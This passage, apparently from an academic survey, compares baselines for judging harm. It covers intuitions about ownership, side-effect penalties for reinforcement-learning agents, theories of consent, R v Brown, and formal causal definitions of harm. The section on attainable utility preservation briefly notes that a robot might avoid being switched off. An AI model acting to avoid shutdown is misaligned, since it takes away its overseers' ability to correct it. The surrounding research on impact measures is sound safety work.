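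Work can also give someone a claim. In experiments by Kanngiesser and Hood, reported in *Not by labor alone* (2014), participants decided who owned something an artist had made from another person's materials. They were more willing to give it to the artist if the materials were cheap, and if the work had made them more valuable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *An intuitive sense of property*, Kanngiesser and other colleagues had also tested whether creative work could override the usual preference for the first owner in three- and four-year-olds. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the findings as showing that it can.

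These clues can point to different people. Xiao and colleagues asked 108 people in China to divide 100 points among the claimants in each of 42 disputes. In one set of disputes, someone makes an object out of another person's material. The maker's average share was 43 points lower for a gold necklace than for a rabbit woven from grass. The stories also differed in other ways, so the material's value may not explain the whole drop, but Kanngiesser and Hood's results also suggest that more valuable material weakens the maker's claim.

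For a sword forged from someone else's iron, one group of respondents gave the smith about 14 points and another gave about 70. Across the 42 disputes, respondents converged on one answer in 18, split into distinct camps in 14, and disagreed without clear camps in 10. People who know an object's whole history may therefore still disagree about who owns it.

### Penalizing changes to the world

Designers of artificial agents face a related problem when they try to prevent damage. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number the designer assigns to outcomes. If the designer rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly but forgets to account for a vase in its path, the robot loses no reward by breaking the vase. Nobody can list every object a robot should leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general penalty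 on disturbing the environment, known as an impact measure.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's total reward as

*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *b*),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the robot has brought about, *b* is a baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* falls short of *b* or differs from it, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Here *b* is a complete arrangement of the environment, not a person's level of well-being.

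They compare three baselines. The starting state is the environment as the robot found it. The inaction baseline is the environment as it would be if the robot had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the environment as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The first is a version of the earlier state, the other two are versions of what would otherwise have happened, and none of them refers to what anyone is owed.

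Penalizing a robot for changes from the starting state can make it interfere with other people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so some penalties led the robot to take the sushi off the belt. The inaction baseline prevents this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the robot had done nothing. But with this baseline, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the robot's help. The stepwise version solved both problems in these experiments.

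Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so a robot gardener could let Ann's flowers die. Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about a robot driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. They suggest comparing the robot's actions with following the road instead, a baseline of what normally happens.

Their measure *d* is relative reachability. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be how easily the robot can get from state *x* to state *y*. In the simplest version, for an environment without chance, it is 1 if the robot can get there at all and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) With |*S*| possible states,

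*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0),

where the sum runs over every state *y*. In words, the penalty is the average loss in the robot's ability to reach each state. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so it costs more.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a more general measure called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the robot some extra reward functions besides the real one. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total amount of extra reward *i* that the robot could collect by taking action *a* in state *s* and then doing its best to collect that reward. If ∅ means doing nothing, then the robot's reward becomes

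*r* − *λ* · Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅),

where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The robot pays for any change in its ability to pursue the extra goals, including an improvement. Turner and colleagues count improvements because a robot could otherwise avoid being switched off without paying for it.

The extra rewards do not have to describe anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one test, five were enough to discourage unwanted side effects. Their explanation is that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves it.

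### Two apples

Suppose a robot has to make apple juice for Ann. It stands in the middle of a row of three squares, with an apple on the square on each side. When it steps onto an apple, it turns the apple into juice. Ann wants one glass, worth 1 point, and nothing else in the room moves. One apple belongs to Ann and the other to Ben, who has not offered it to anyone.

There are eight possible states: one with both apples, two with only the right apple (the robot can be on the left or middle square), two with only the left apple, and three with neither. From its starting position, the robot can reach all eight. If it goes left, it can no longer reach the three in which the left apple exists, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 3/8, or 0.375. Going right also rules out three states, so the penalty is the same.

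We can apply attainable utility preservation with two extra rewards. One gives a point for each step the left apple exists, and the other does the same for the right apple. If rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay, an apple that lasts forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the robot juices the left apple, it gets only the current point from the first reward, a change of 9, and the second reward doesn't change. The penalty before multiplying by *λ* is 9/20, or 0.45. Going right gives the same penalty.

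| The robot's move | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | If the left apple is Ann's | If the right apple is Ann's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.375 | 0.45 | Ann drinks her own apple | The robot takes Ben's apple |
| Right | 0.375 | 0.45 | The robot takes Ben's apple | Ann drinks her own apple |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | Nobody loses an apple | Nobody loses an apple |

The robot has no reason to prefer one apple to the other. Changing the size of the penalty does not help. If *β* is above about 2.7, or *λ* is above about 2.2, the robot leaves both apples alone, even though Ann is entitled to one of them. Below these values, the robot picks an apple without regard to who owns it.

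The argument does not depend on the two sides being symmetrical. If the extra reward for the left apple is doubled, the penalty is 0.6 for going left and 0.3 for going right, so the robot goes right whether the right apple is Ann's or Ben's. More generally, suppose two worlds have the same possible states, available actions and rules about what follows from each action, and differ only in who owns an apple. Any penalty that a designer calculates from those states, actions and rules must be equal in both worlds. If the task reward is equal too, the same course of action scores best in both, although what the robot should do may differ between them.

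Under the simplest version of relative reachability, a reversible theft can go unpenalized. If the robot wheels Ben's bicycle into Ann's garage and could wheel it back, every state remains reachable, so the penalty is zero.

### Clearing away the user's own shed

The same penalties can discourage changes that harm nobody. Suppose Ann asks a robot to tear down her old shed. Most people would see no harm in this, since the shed is hers and she wants it gone. But once the shed is down, the robot can no longer reach any state in which it is standing, so the penalty may be as large as if the robot had torn down Ben's shed.

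Krakovna and colleagues address this problem with the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They expect the reward for the omelette to exceed the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase are not worth the penalty for breaking it. This works if everything the designer wants is worth more than everything the designer would forbid.

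It fails if Ann's request is worth less than the robot could gain by damaging someone else's property. Say that removing either shed has a *d* of 10, Ann's request is worth 6 points, and going straight through Ben's shed on another job would save the robot 8 points. The robot will do what Ann asked only if 10*β* is less than 6, and it will leave Ben's shed alone only if 10*β* is more than 8, so no value of *β* achieves both. Ann could raise the reward for clearing her own shed, but then she would be using the task reward to distinguish her shed from Ben's because the penalty doesn't.

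Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, found this second kind of error in a simulation. Their robot could put batteries into a toy train, which stopped after ten steps unless its battery was replaced. The people wanted the train to keep running, but the relative reachability penalty treated using up a battery as a side effect. When the task reward did not include the train, the robot let it stop. When the reward included the train, the robot replaced the battery only if the penalty was small.

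### The traces that ownership leaves

A critic could fairly object that the two-apple argument works only because the example leaves out the physical facts that make one apple Ben's. In a real kitchen, Ben's apple might have his name on it. He would remember buying it, the store might have a record of the sale, and he would complain if someone took it. Two real worlds could hardly differ in who owns an apple without also differing in someone's memory or records.

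This objection limits the argument. If the robot's description of the world is detailed enough, it may contain evidence of ownership, but a penalty does not automatically use that evidence. Suppose each apple in the example has a sticker with its owner's name. The two worlds now look different to the robot, but juicing Ben's apple still rules out three of eight states, and so does juicing Ann's. This is because relative reachability gives every state the same weight, whatever names are on the apples.

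People's reactions can change the penalty. Suppose Ben's apple is on the left, and as soon as the robot juices it, he locks the robot in that square for good. That leaves five possible states. Going left rules out four of them, for a penalty of 0.8, and going right rules out two, for a penalty of 0.4. If Ben's apple were on the right, these figures would be reversed, so the penalty now depends on which apple is his.

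But it does so by counting the trouble that Ben causes the robot. If Ben is asleep, or too timid to object, the penalty is again 0.375 for either apple. And if an irritable neighbor locked the robot in whenever Ann used her own apple, the penalty would count against using it, even though it is hers. A penalty based on reactions measures how strongly people resist, which is only a rough guide to what they are owed.

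Krakovna and colleagues suggest another way for the penalty to reflect ownership. The designer could give some states more weight than others, and the robot could learn these weights from human feedback. If people objected whenever it took someone else's apple, the weights might start to track ownership. But a weight on "the left apple exists" would protect the wrong apple if Ann and Ben changed places. The robot would need a weight on "Ben's apple exists", so it would still have to know which apple was Ben's.

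Some facts about ownership may leave no usable trace. If someone swaps Ann's and Ben's identical apples overnight and nobody notices, most people would probably say that Ben's apple is now on Ann's side. It would be unreasonable to fault a robot for missing the swap, since no person could tell the apples apart either, but the example shows that ownership can depend on an object's history even when its present state gives no sign of it.

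### Counting what other people lose

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the robot itself can still do. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose measuring what it leaves for other people. When the robot finishes, it receives

*α*₁*r* + *γα*₂ Σ *P*(*V*)*V*(*s*),

where each *V* is a guess about how well things will go for someone from the final state *s*, *P*(*V*) is the probability of that guess, and *γ* discounts the future. The numbers *α*₁ and *α*₂ set how much the robot cares about its own task and about others.

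In one of their simulations, two agents need the same key to enter a factory. If the first agent ignores the second, it leaves with the key, and the two score −24 and −123. If it gives even slight weight to the second agent's outcome (*α*₂ above about 0.011), it spends one more step returning the key, and the scores become −25 and −33. Nobody in the simulation owns the key, and the first agent returns it because the second needs it.

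In another simulation, one agent loses 20 points whenever someone walks through its garden. A robot that cares a little about this agent takes a longer path. A robot with *α*₂ = 10 gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps out a third agent as well. The robot responds to the 20-point loss and has no separate information about property. If the agent instead lost 20 points because it hated seeing people on a public path, the robot would have the same reason to fence off that path.

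This method does better with the apples if Ben loses more from the loss of his own apple than Ann does. But if Ben wants both apples more than Ann wants either, the robot has a reason to give him Ann's apple. The method counts setbacks to people's interests, Feinberg's first sense of harm, but does not account for whether anyone was wronged.

Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that penalizes making people worse off but gives no credit for making them better off. It replaces *V*(*s*) with the smaller of *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. Suppose Ben has lent Ann his bicycle, which is worth 100 to whoever has it, and the robot could return it to him. For simplicity, give the two people equal weight and ignore probabilities. If the robot returns the bicycle, Ann's value falls from 100 to 0 and Ben's gain doesn't count, so their values sum to 0. If it leaves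 the bicycle with Ann, the sum is 100. The robot would therefore help Ann keep Ben's bicycle. An onlooker makes the same mistake by measuring losses from the earlier state instead of from what is owed.

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained how a robot would learn realistic values for other people, and that different people's gains and losses may not be on the same scale.

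### Inferring preferences from the room

Shah and colleagues have a robot infer what people want from how they have arranged their surroundings. If a house is full of unbroken vases, the people who live there have probably been walking around them. For each of many possible sets of preferences, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the past behavior that could have produced the present state. It then chooses the preferences that make that state most likely.

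Shah and colleagues' robot avoided a vase and a toy train without being told to, and it replaced the train's battery. It also broke a vase that was far from any route the resident would have taken. The resident would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot could not infer her preference from the vase's condition.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a clean carpet next to a paved path. If nobody has walked on the carpet, a robot can infer that it shouldn't either. Ownership leaves similar evidence. Suppose an apple has been in a shared kitchen for five days. If it were free for anyone to take, it would have a 50 percent chance of being left there each day, and if it were Ben's, a 95 percent chance. Its chance of remaining all five days is about 3 percent in the first case and 77 percent in the second. A robot that initially thought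 the two cases equally likely should now be about 96 percent sure that the apple is Ben's.

The apple might also still be there because nobody in the house likes apples. To distinguish the two explanations, the robot would need other evidence, such as whether people eat other apples. It would also need a model of several people with different rights, whereas Shah and colleagues' method assumes a single resident with one set of preferences. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach from small grids to simulated physical movement, but kept the basic idea that the present state already reflects what people want.

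That assumption is least reliable where people have wronged each other. If a thief has put Ann's bicycle neatly in his garage, its position reflects his preferences. A robot that learned only from his garage could infer that the bicycle should stay there.

### Making ownership an explicit variable

A more direct solution is to include ownership in the robot's description of the world. Let *q* be the probability that an action uses something without its owner's permission. The robot's reward then falls by *κq*, where *κ* sets how serious unpermitted use is. Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure that the left apple is Ben's and the right one is Ann's. With *β* and *κ* both equal to 1, going left is worth 1 − 0.375 − 0.9 = −0.275, and going right is worth 1 − 0.375 − 0.1 = 0.525. If the robot learns that it had the owners reversed, the two values switch.

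This does not help with Ann's shed, because the penalty on physical change still applies. The designer would also have to waive that penalty for things the user owns and has asked the robot to change. The waiver should cover only the shed. If Ben's fence is attached to it, knocking down the fence should still be penalized.

Some robots already keep track of who owns what. Tan and colleagues' robot stores a probability that each person owns each object, along with rules about what it may do with owned objects. *Whose Is This?* (2026) describes a system that estimates ownership from information about people and how they have used things, accounts for borrowing, and asks questions when its estimates are uncertain. *COOL* (2026) describes a system that updates its estimates when an object changes hands.

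Research on side effects seems to have developed largely separately from this work. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still compares each action with doing nothing for one step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts *λ* during use to limit how often bad outcomes occur. A designer could presumably use a score that depends on ownership, but would have to build it first.

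Some researchers represent rules or rights directly. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) scores an agent's compliance with each norm separately from its task. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a proposal by Bajgar and Horenovsky that a capable system should learn to recognize plans that risk violating people's negative rights (rights against interference) and refuse to carry them out, whatever its other goals. Such a system could treat the two apples differently if it could work out who owned each one.

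It would also need a way to handle disputes. Respondents in Xiao and colleagues' survey disagreed about whether a sword made from someone else's iron belongs to the smith or to the owner of the iron. Recording a single owner would misrepresent one of the two camps, and averaging their answers would represent neither. Splitting the probability between the two claimants would also be wrong, because a probability of one half expresses uncertainty about who the owner is, while these respondents knew all the facts and disagreed about what followed from them. A robot has good reason to leave the sword where it is until the claimants settle the dispute or both give permission.

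## How consent turns a harm into an acceptable loss

The robot may move the sword if the smith and the owner of the iron both agree, even though the physical effect is the same as it would be without their consent. Between people, consent likewise distinguishes a surgeon's cut from the same cut made by an attacker, and a nose broken in a boxing match from one broken in a mugging.

Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, describes consent as a power to create and remove other people's rights and duties by deciding to. For example, Ben has a duty to leave Ann's bicycle alone until she tells him he can take it. American law relies on this power throughout. Pozen and Levinson (2026) point out that consent separates neighborliness from trespass, and an enforceable contract from a promise that binds nobody.

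According to Hurd, consent can make an otherwise wrong act right, or it can give someone a right to do something that is still wrong. Suppose Ben accepts Ann's bicycle as a gift, knowing she needs it to get to work. Ann can't accuse him of theft, but her friends may think he should have refused. In *The Normative Force of Consent* (2024), Hurd later sorted eight accounts of consent along similar lines. On six of them, consent removes the other person's duty, while on the other two it only prevents the person who gave it from complaining afterwards.

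### Three accounts of what consent does

For judgments of harm, three accounts matter most.

On the cancellation account, which Feinberg holds, consent removes the wrong but leaves the setback. A patient who consents to having her appendix out still has a wound, pain and two weeks off work, but the surgeon has not wronged her. This view matches the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* (roughly, "nobody wrongs a willing person"). Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* begins with the same maxim.

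On the baseline account, consent changes what a patient is owed. Once she agrees to surgery, her surgeon's duty not to cut her becomes a duty to operate carefully. The wound lowers her well-being *w*, but her consent has already lowered the baseline *b*, so she loses nothing she was owed.

On the evidence account, an onlooker who sees someone agree to something can infer that the person probably expects to gain from it, because people rarely agree to things they expect to make them worse off. Consent changes neither duties nor baselines on this account.

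The accounts lead to different judgments when someone consents to something and ends up worse off. Ann might give Ben her bicycle on a whim, with no pressure from him, and badly regret it a week later. Or a patient whose well-being is 50 out of 100 might consent to an operation that has a 95 percent chance of raising it to 80 and a 5 percent chance of lowering it to 20. Agreeing is sensible, since her well-being after the operation would be 77 on average. The surgeon makes no mistakes, but her well-being falls to 20.

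| | Cancellation account | Baseline account | Evidence account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann regrets her gift | She lost a bicycle, but Ben did not wrong her | No loss: Ben did not owe her the bicycle after she gave it away | A loss: her regret outweighs the evidence of her agreement |
| The operation fails | She lost 30, but the surgeon did not wrong her | No loss: he owed her a careful operation, and she got one | A loss of 30, from a gamble that was worth taking |

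The cancellation account seems the most natural for the operation, because it would be strange to tell the patient that she had lost nothing. The baseline account can avoid this problem by covering only what she lost *at the surgeon's hands*, but then it adds little to the cancellation account.

If consent were only evidence of a gain, as the evidence account holds, better evidence could replace it. Suppose Ben knows for certain that Ann would rather have his bicycle than the $200 in her drawer. On this account, taking the money and leaving the bicycle would be as acceptable as a trade she had agreed to. Most people would still call him a thief. They seem to care about Ann's control over her money as well as how well off she ends up. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* calls the view that consent mainly serves such control the Gate Opener Model. The paper objects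 that this model neglects how the way we secure control affects our relationships with other people.

The evidence account works better when the person can't be asked for consent. A doctor who finds an unconscious patient has to guess what the patient would agree to, and the best guide is usually what would be good for the patient by her own standards.

### A competent person's careless yes

Consent is valid when it makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person's consent is valid only if she is capable of autonomous decisions, agrees voluntarily, and understands what she is authorizing.

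It isn't obvious whether someone who can decide well must also use that capacity for her consent to be valid. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested how ordinary people judge this. In one vignette, a doctor offers Marvin elective surgery for ankle pain, and Marvin says yes. Depending on the version, respondents read that he thought the decision through carefully, that he could have but didn't bother, or that he was incapable of doing so. Parallel vignettes dealt with sex after a date and with letting the police into a home. Respondents then rated statements such as "Marvin's 'yes' didn't count as consent" on a seven-point scale. The researchers combined these ratings so that higher numbers mean more valid consent.

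A second study described only the surgery and stated outright that it was the wrong choice for both the careless Marvin and the incapable Marvin. In this study, Marvin failed to think because of an impulse, peer pressure, a superstition or a lack of information.

In the third study, Jessica is in the hospital when Sam asks whether he can sell her diamond bracelet, which is precious to her. He only wants the money and suspects she will regret the sale. She says yes, and he sells the bracelet online to Melanie, who knows none of this.

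| | Thought it through | Could have, but didn't | Incapable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (364 people): valid consent | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| First study: it was the right choice | 5.05 | 4.19 | 3.47 |
| Second study (384 people): valid consent | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Bracelet (153 people): valid consent | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |
| Bracelet: Melanie is now the rightful owner | 81% | 57% | 21% |

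In the first two studies, a thoughtless yes counted for about as much as a considered one, even when respondents knew that Marvin had chosen badly. This suggests that people don't treat consent as evidence of a gain, since a thoughtless yes should then count for much less. The bracelet study is less clear, because Jessica's carelessness lowered the ratings. But respondents also thought the careless Jessica was less *capable* of rational decisions than the careful one, so doubts about her competence may explain the lower ratings. The researchers also excluded about half the people they recruited for this study, mostly for failing attention checks.

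Incapacity did not always cancel consent, either. In both surgery studies, the average rating for the incapable person stayed above the midpoint of 4.

The bracelet study also supports Hurd's idea that consent can give someone a right to do wrong. When Jessica was careless, most respondents thought that Melanie owned the bracelet, yet on average they strongly disagreed that Sam had acted permissibly in selling it. The results can't be used to decide between the cancellation and baseline accounts, because respondents weren't asked whether Jessica had been harmed.

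### Threats and offers

A person who hands over her wallet at gunpoint has agreed to something, but not voluntarily, unlike someone who pays the same amount for a bicycle. One way to explain the difference is that the robber made a threat and the seller made an offer, but telling threats from offers requires a baseline.

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick defined a threat as a proposal that makes the consequences of someone's action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer as one that makes them better. "Expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what morality requires.

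Suppose Ben has stolen Ann's bicycle and tells her he will return it for $50. This is an offer compared with what would have happened if he had said nothing, since he would have kept the bicycle, but compared with what he owes her, it is a threat to withhold her own bicycle unless she pays.

Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. The slave can expect to be beaten, though morality requires that he not be. Nozick suggested that when what is expected and what is morally required differ, we should judge the proposal against whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. The same goes for a dealer who has always sold drugs to an addict and now refuses to unless the addict beats someone up. The dealer doesn't owe anyone drugs, but this is still a threat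 because the addict prefers the usual arrangement.

Nozick suggests using either a descriptive norm or an entitlement as the baseline, whichever is better for the recipient. This may be too generous to recipients. If a company has always paid a bonus and now pays it only to staff who work on a Saturday, this counts as a threat under his suggestion. But most respondents in the Canadian telephone surveys did not think it unfair for a company to stop its usual bonus altogether.

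The baseline account also seems slightly circular. On this account, consent determines what Ann is owed, but we have to know what she is owed to decide whether her consent was valid. We can avoid the circularity by judging her consent by the entitlements people had before the proposal, but then consent can't be the source of every entitlement.

People can also feel pressured without being threatened. According to Behavioral Scientist's *How Psychology Could Change the Way We Understand Consent*, over 90 percent of American police searches are done with the person's consent, and in some cases more than 99 percent of those asked agree. Officers don't have to tell people they may refuse. Sommers and Vanessa Bohns asked people in a laboratory to hand over their phones for a search. The Scholars Strategy Network reports that almost all of them did, though far fewer people in a separate sample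 expected this. When nearly everyone agrees, an onlooker can infer very little about who wanted to be searched.

### Agreeing because of a lie

Most lawyers and philosophers think fraud invalidates consent. Feinberg saw no difference in principle between taking someone's property with consent obtained by fraud and taking it without consent. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, found that ordinary people often disagree.

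In each of her vignettes, one person will agree to something only if a condition is met. The other person knows this and gets her agreement by lying that it is met. In one, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, so Frank, who is married, tells her that he isn't. Respondents rated whether she consented on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

| What the lie was about | Respondents | Average consent rating |
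|---|---|---|
| Whether a sexual partner is married | 100 | 77 |
| Whether insurance covers ankle surgery | 97 | 67 |
| What the police are searching for | 58 | 82 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
| Whether a house has termites | 48 | 73 |

Most people in a nationally representative sample also saw consent in all five cases. They still thought the liars had done wrong, rating Frank's behavior an average of 85 on a 100-point scale of wrongness.

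Sommers tested whether respondents only meant that Ellen had said yes. In the test, 111 people read either a similar story about a married man's lie or one in which a man threatens to spread a woman's embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. The woman says yes in both stories. Ratings of consent averaged 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat, although a pilot group had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong. So respondents didn't count every yes as consent, nor did they deny consent whenever someone behaved badly.

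The surgery results are more mixed than the headline finding suggests. In another experiment, a surgeon who is already operating on Sophia's ankle also fixes a bunion on her other foot. She has told him not to do this if she would have to pay for it herself. In one version, he admits that her insurance won't cover it, she refuses, and he does it anyway. In the other, he lies about the coverage and she agrees. Respondents' ratings of her consent averaged 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie. They also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes when he had lied than when she had refused, so her agreement, though based on a lie, made some moral difference to them. But 42 is still below the midpoint of the scale. After the lie, 60 percent would have found him liable for battery, compared with 69 percent after the refusal, a difference that could easily be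 due to chance.

Some lies defeat consent almost completely. When a man got into a woman's bed by pretending to be his twin brother, her boyfriend, consent averaged only 26. Sommers suspected that people care about whether a lie concerns the essence of the act. To separate this from how much the lie mattered to the victim, she ran an experiment with 604 people. In one of its vignettes, Brett volunteers to be examined in front of medical students because he wants to do something useful. The professor either lies about whether the students will learn anything, which matters a lot to Brett, or says that he will examine Brett's abdomen and then examines his ears, which matters less. Respondents saw *more* consent when the lie was about the thing Brett cared about. (Language models have since reproduced this pattern, as Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, reports.)

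This counts against the evidence account, because a lie about Brett's main reason for volunteering removes the grounds for inferring that he expected to gain, while a switch from abdomen to ears leaves them mostly intact. The baseline account fits better, since Brett gave up his claim not to have his abdomen examined but kept his claim about his ears. However, it fits only if permission attaches to a kind of act, whatever the person's reasons for allowing it. Sommers objects that this defeats the purpose of consent, which is to let people decide for themselves what matters.

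The "essence" of an act is also hard to define. If people call a lie essential because it defeats consent, it is circular to say that the lie defeats consent because it is essential. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) therefore argues for a measure of essence that doesn't rely on consent.

Respondents' judgments of consent did not seem to depend on whether things went badly. In a case where a man lies about having HIV, ratings of his partner's consent averaged 49 if she caught the virus and 54 if she didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that people still count someone as having consented to a risk after it goes wrong, though again nobody asked respondents how much harm the partner had suffered.

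The ordinary view has some support among philosophers. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* argues that neither false beliefs nor ignorance compromises a person's autonomy. This view can also cost people money, because a person who thinks she consented may not realize that she can complain. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that contract clauses nobody had read still worked against consumers after they discovered that they had been deceived.

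### Where permission stops

Consent covers only some acts and can have a time limit, as when Ann lends Ben her bicycle for the weekend. European data protection law applies the same idea to personal information. It requires consent for each purpose and lets people withdraw it at any time.

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that consent no longer makes a loss acceptable in this way when companies train generative AI on people's data. An actor might let a company use recordings of his voice for audiobooks, and the resulting system could then produce political endorsements in his voice. He could not have foreseen every use when he agreed. Withdrawing consent is also difficult, because removing the influence of his recordings may mean retraining the whole system.

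Whether someone can withdraw consent depends on what kind she gave. Ann can usually cancel a permission, such as letting Ben borrow her bicycle, and is then owed what she was owed before. She can't cancel a sale just because she has changed her mind, since the bicycle is no longer hers. On the baseline account, a loan lowers her baseline temporarily, while a sale lowers it permanently in exchange for the price. Some permissions can't be cancelled with immediate effect. A patient can tell her surgeon to stop halfway through an operation, but he may have to close the wound first.

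Consent also affects only the claims of the person who gives it. Ann can let Ben burn leaves in her yard, but she can't agree on her neighbor's behalf to breathe the smoke. If she and Ben own the bicycle together, he can't sell her half without her consent. Melanie's case is harder because someone innocent has to bear the loss. If Jessica's consent was invalid, either Jessica loses her bracelet or Melanie, who bought it in good faith, has to give it up.

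### Injuries that consent does not excuse

In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, voted three to two to uphold the convictions of a group of men who had injured one another during consensual sadomasochistic sex. None of the men had complained or suffered permanent injury. The majority ruled that consent is no defense to causing actual bodily harm, which can be fairly minor, unless the activity falls within a recognized exception such as surgery, boxing or tattooing.

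Parliament later put part of this rule into statute. Under section 71 of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, a defendant in England and Wales can't use as a defence the victim's consent to serious harm for sexual gratification. Serious harm includes actual bodily harm, but the section makes an exception for passing on a sexually transmitted infection.

There is a decent case for a limit of this kind. Campaigners for the 2021 provision pointed to men who had killed women and then claimed that the women had agreed to rough sex. A dead woman can't contradict such a claim, and a frightened partner may not dare to. Serious injuries are also often irreversible, so a person who changes her mind can't undo the harm. The majority in *Brown* worried about the effect on society of tolerating violence for pleasure.

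On the other side, the men in *Brown* plainly wanted what happened to them. On the cancellation account they had not wronged one another, so under Feinberg's definition there was no harm for the criminal law to prevent. Their repeated participation was also good evidence that they expected to gain. They were deprived of something they were owed only if nobody can give up the claim not to be injured in this way, which is hard to believe given the exceptions the law allows. A boxer may legally try to knock his opponent unconscious. In *R v Wilson* (1996), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had branded his initials on his wife's buttocks at her request, comparing the branding to tattooing.

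Custom explains these results better than the size of the injury does, since the judges let people consent to the injuries that their society already regards as normal. The worry about false claims of consent is a more defensible reason for a limit, and it is strongest when the injury is grave or the victim can't testify. It is much weaker for men who all agreed throughout that they had consented.

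## Formal definitions of harm with a normative default

The judges in *Brown* could rely on their own sense of which injuries were normal, but a program that is supposed to avoid harming people needs a standard it can calculate with. In 2022, two groups of researchers published definitions of harm for this purpose. Both compare what happened with a default that the user chooses.

### A default level of well-being

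Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, consider someone who does *x*, with outcome *o*. Let *u*(*o*) be how good that outcome is for the person affected, and let *d* be the default utility, which serves as the baseline. On their definition, doing *x* harms the person if:

- *u*(*o*) is less than *d*; and
- there is an alternative, *x*′, such that doing *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than some better outcome *o*′.

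The first condition means that withholding a windfall harms nobody. The second excludes shortfalls that nobody could have avoided. If surgery can only temporarily relieve a patient's incurable disease, a successful operation leaves him far below normal health but does not harm him, because no alternative would have done better.

The word "caused" has a technical meaning here, which Halpern had developed earlier. To test whether one thing caused another, we imagine the alternative and may hold some facts as they actually were. Suppose Ben stole Ann's bicycle, but Carl would have stolen it five minutes later if Ben had not. A simple counterfactual test does not count Ben's theft as a cause of Ann's loss, because she would have lost the bicycle anyway. Halpern's test does, because we can hold fixed the fact that Carl did not take the bicycle, and Ann then keeps it if Ben stays at home. This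 test does not refer to norms, so ideas about what people are owed enter the definition mainly through *d*.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) measures the size of the harm, compared with a particular alternative, as

max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*)).

The "min" takes the lower of the default and the alternative outcome, and the "max" keeps the harm from falling below zero. If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest figure that any of them gives. This is the *b* − *w* formula with the baseline capped at *d*. The baseline is *d* unless even the best alternative would have left the person below *d*, in which case it is the outcome of that alternative.

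### The tip

Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100 and the customary tip is $20. She has $30 in her wallet and leaves $12. If we measure the waiter's well-being by the size of his tip, whether and how much Alice harmed him depends on which of three baselines we use.

| Baseline | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default utility (the customary $20) | min(20, 30) − 12 | Harm of 8 |
| Best alternative (all $30) | 30 − 12 | Harm of 18 |
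| Earlier state (no tip yet) | 12 − 0 | Benefit of 12 |

Almost every customer harms the waiter under the second standard, since hardly anyone tips all the money in their wallet, while a customer who leaves no tip does him no harm under the third. The default utility avoids both results.

In Beckers and colleagues' own version, Alice has only $5, the restaurant accepts tips only in cash, and there is no cash machine nearby. If she leaves all $5, she does not harm the waiter, although he gets $15 less than usual. If she leaves $1, the harm is $4. If she has $30 instead, any tip of $20 or more causes no harm, but an agent trying to make the waiter as well off as possible would leave all $30.

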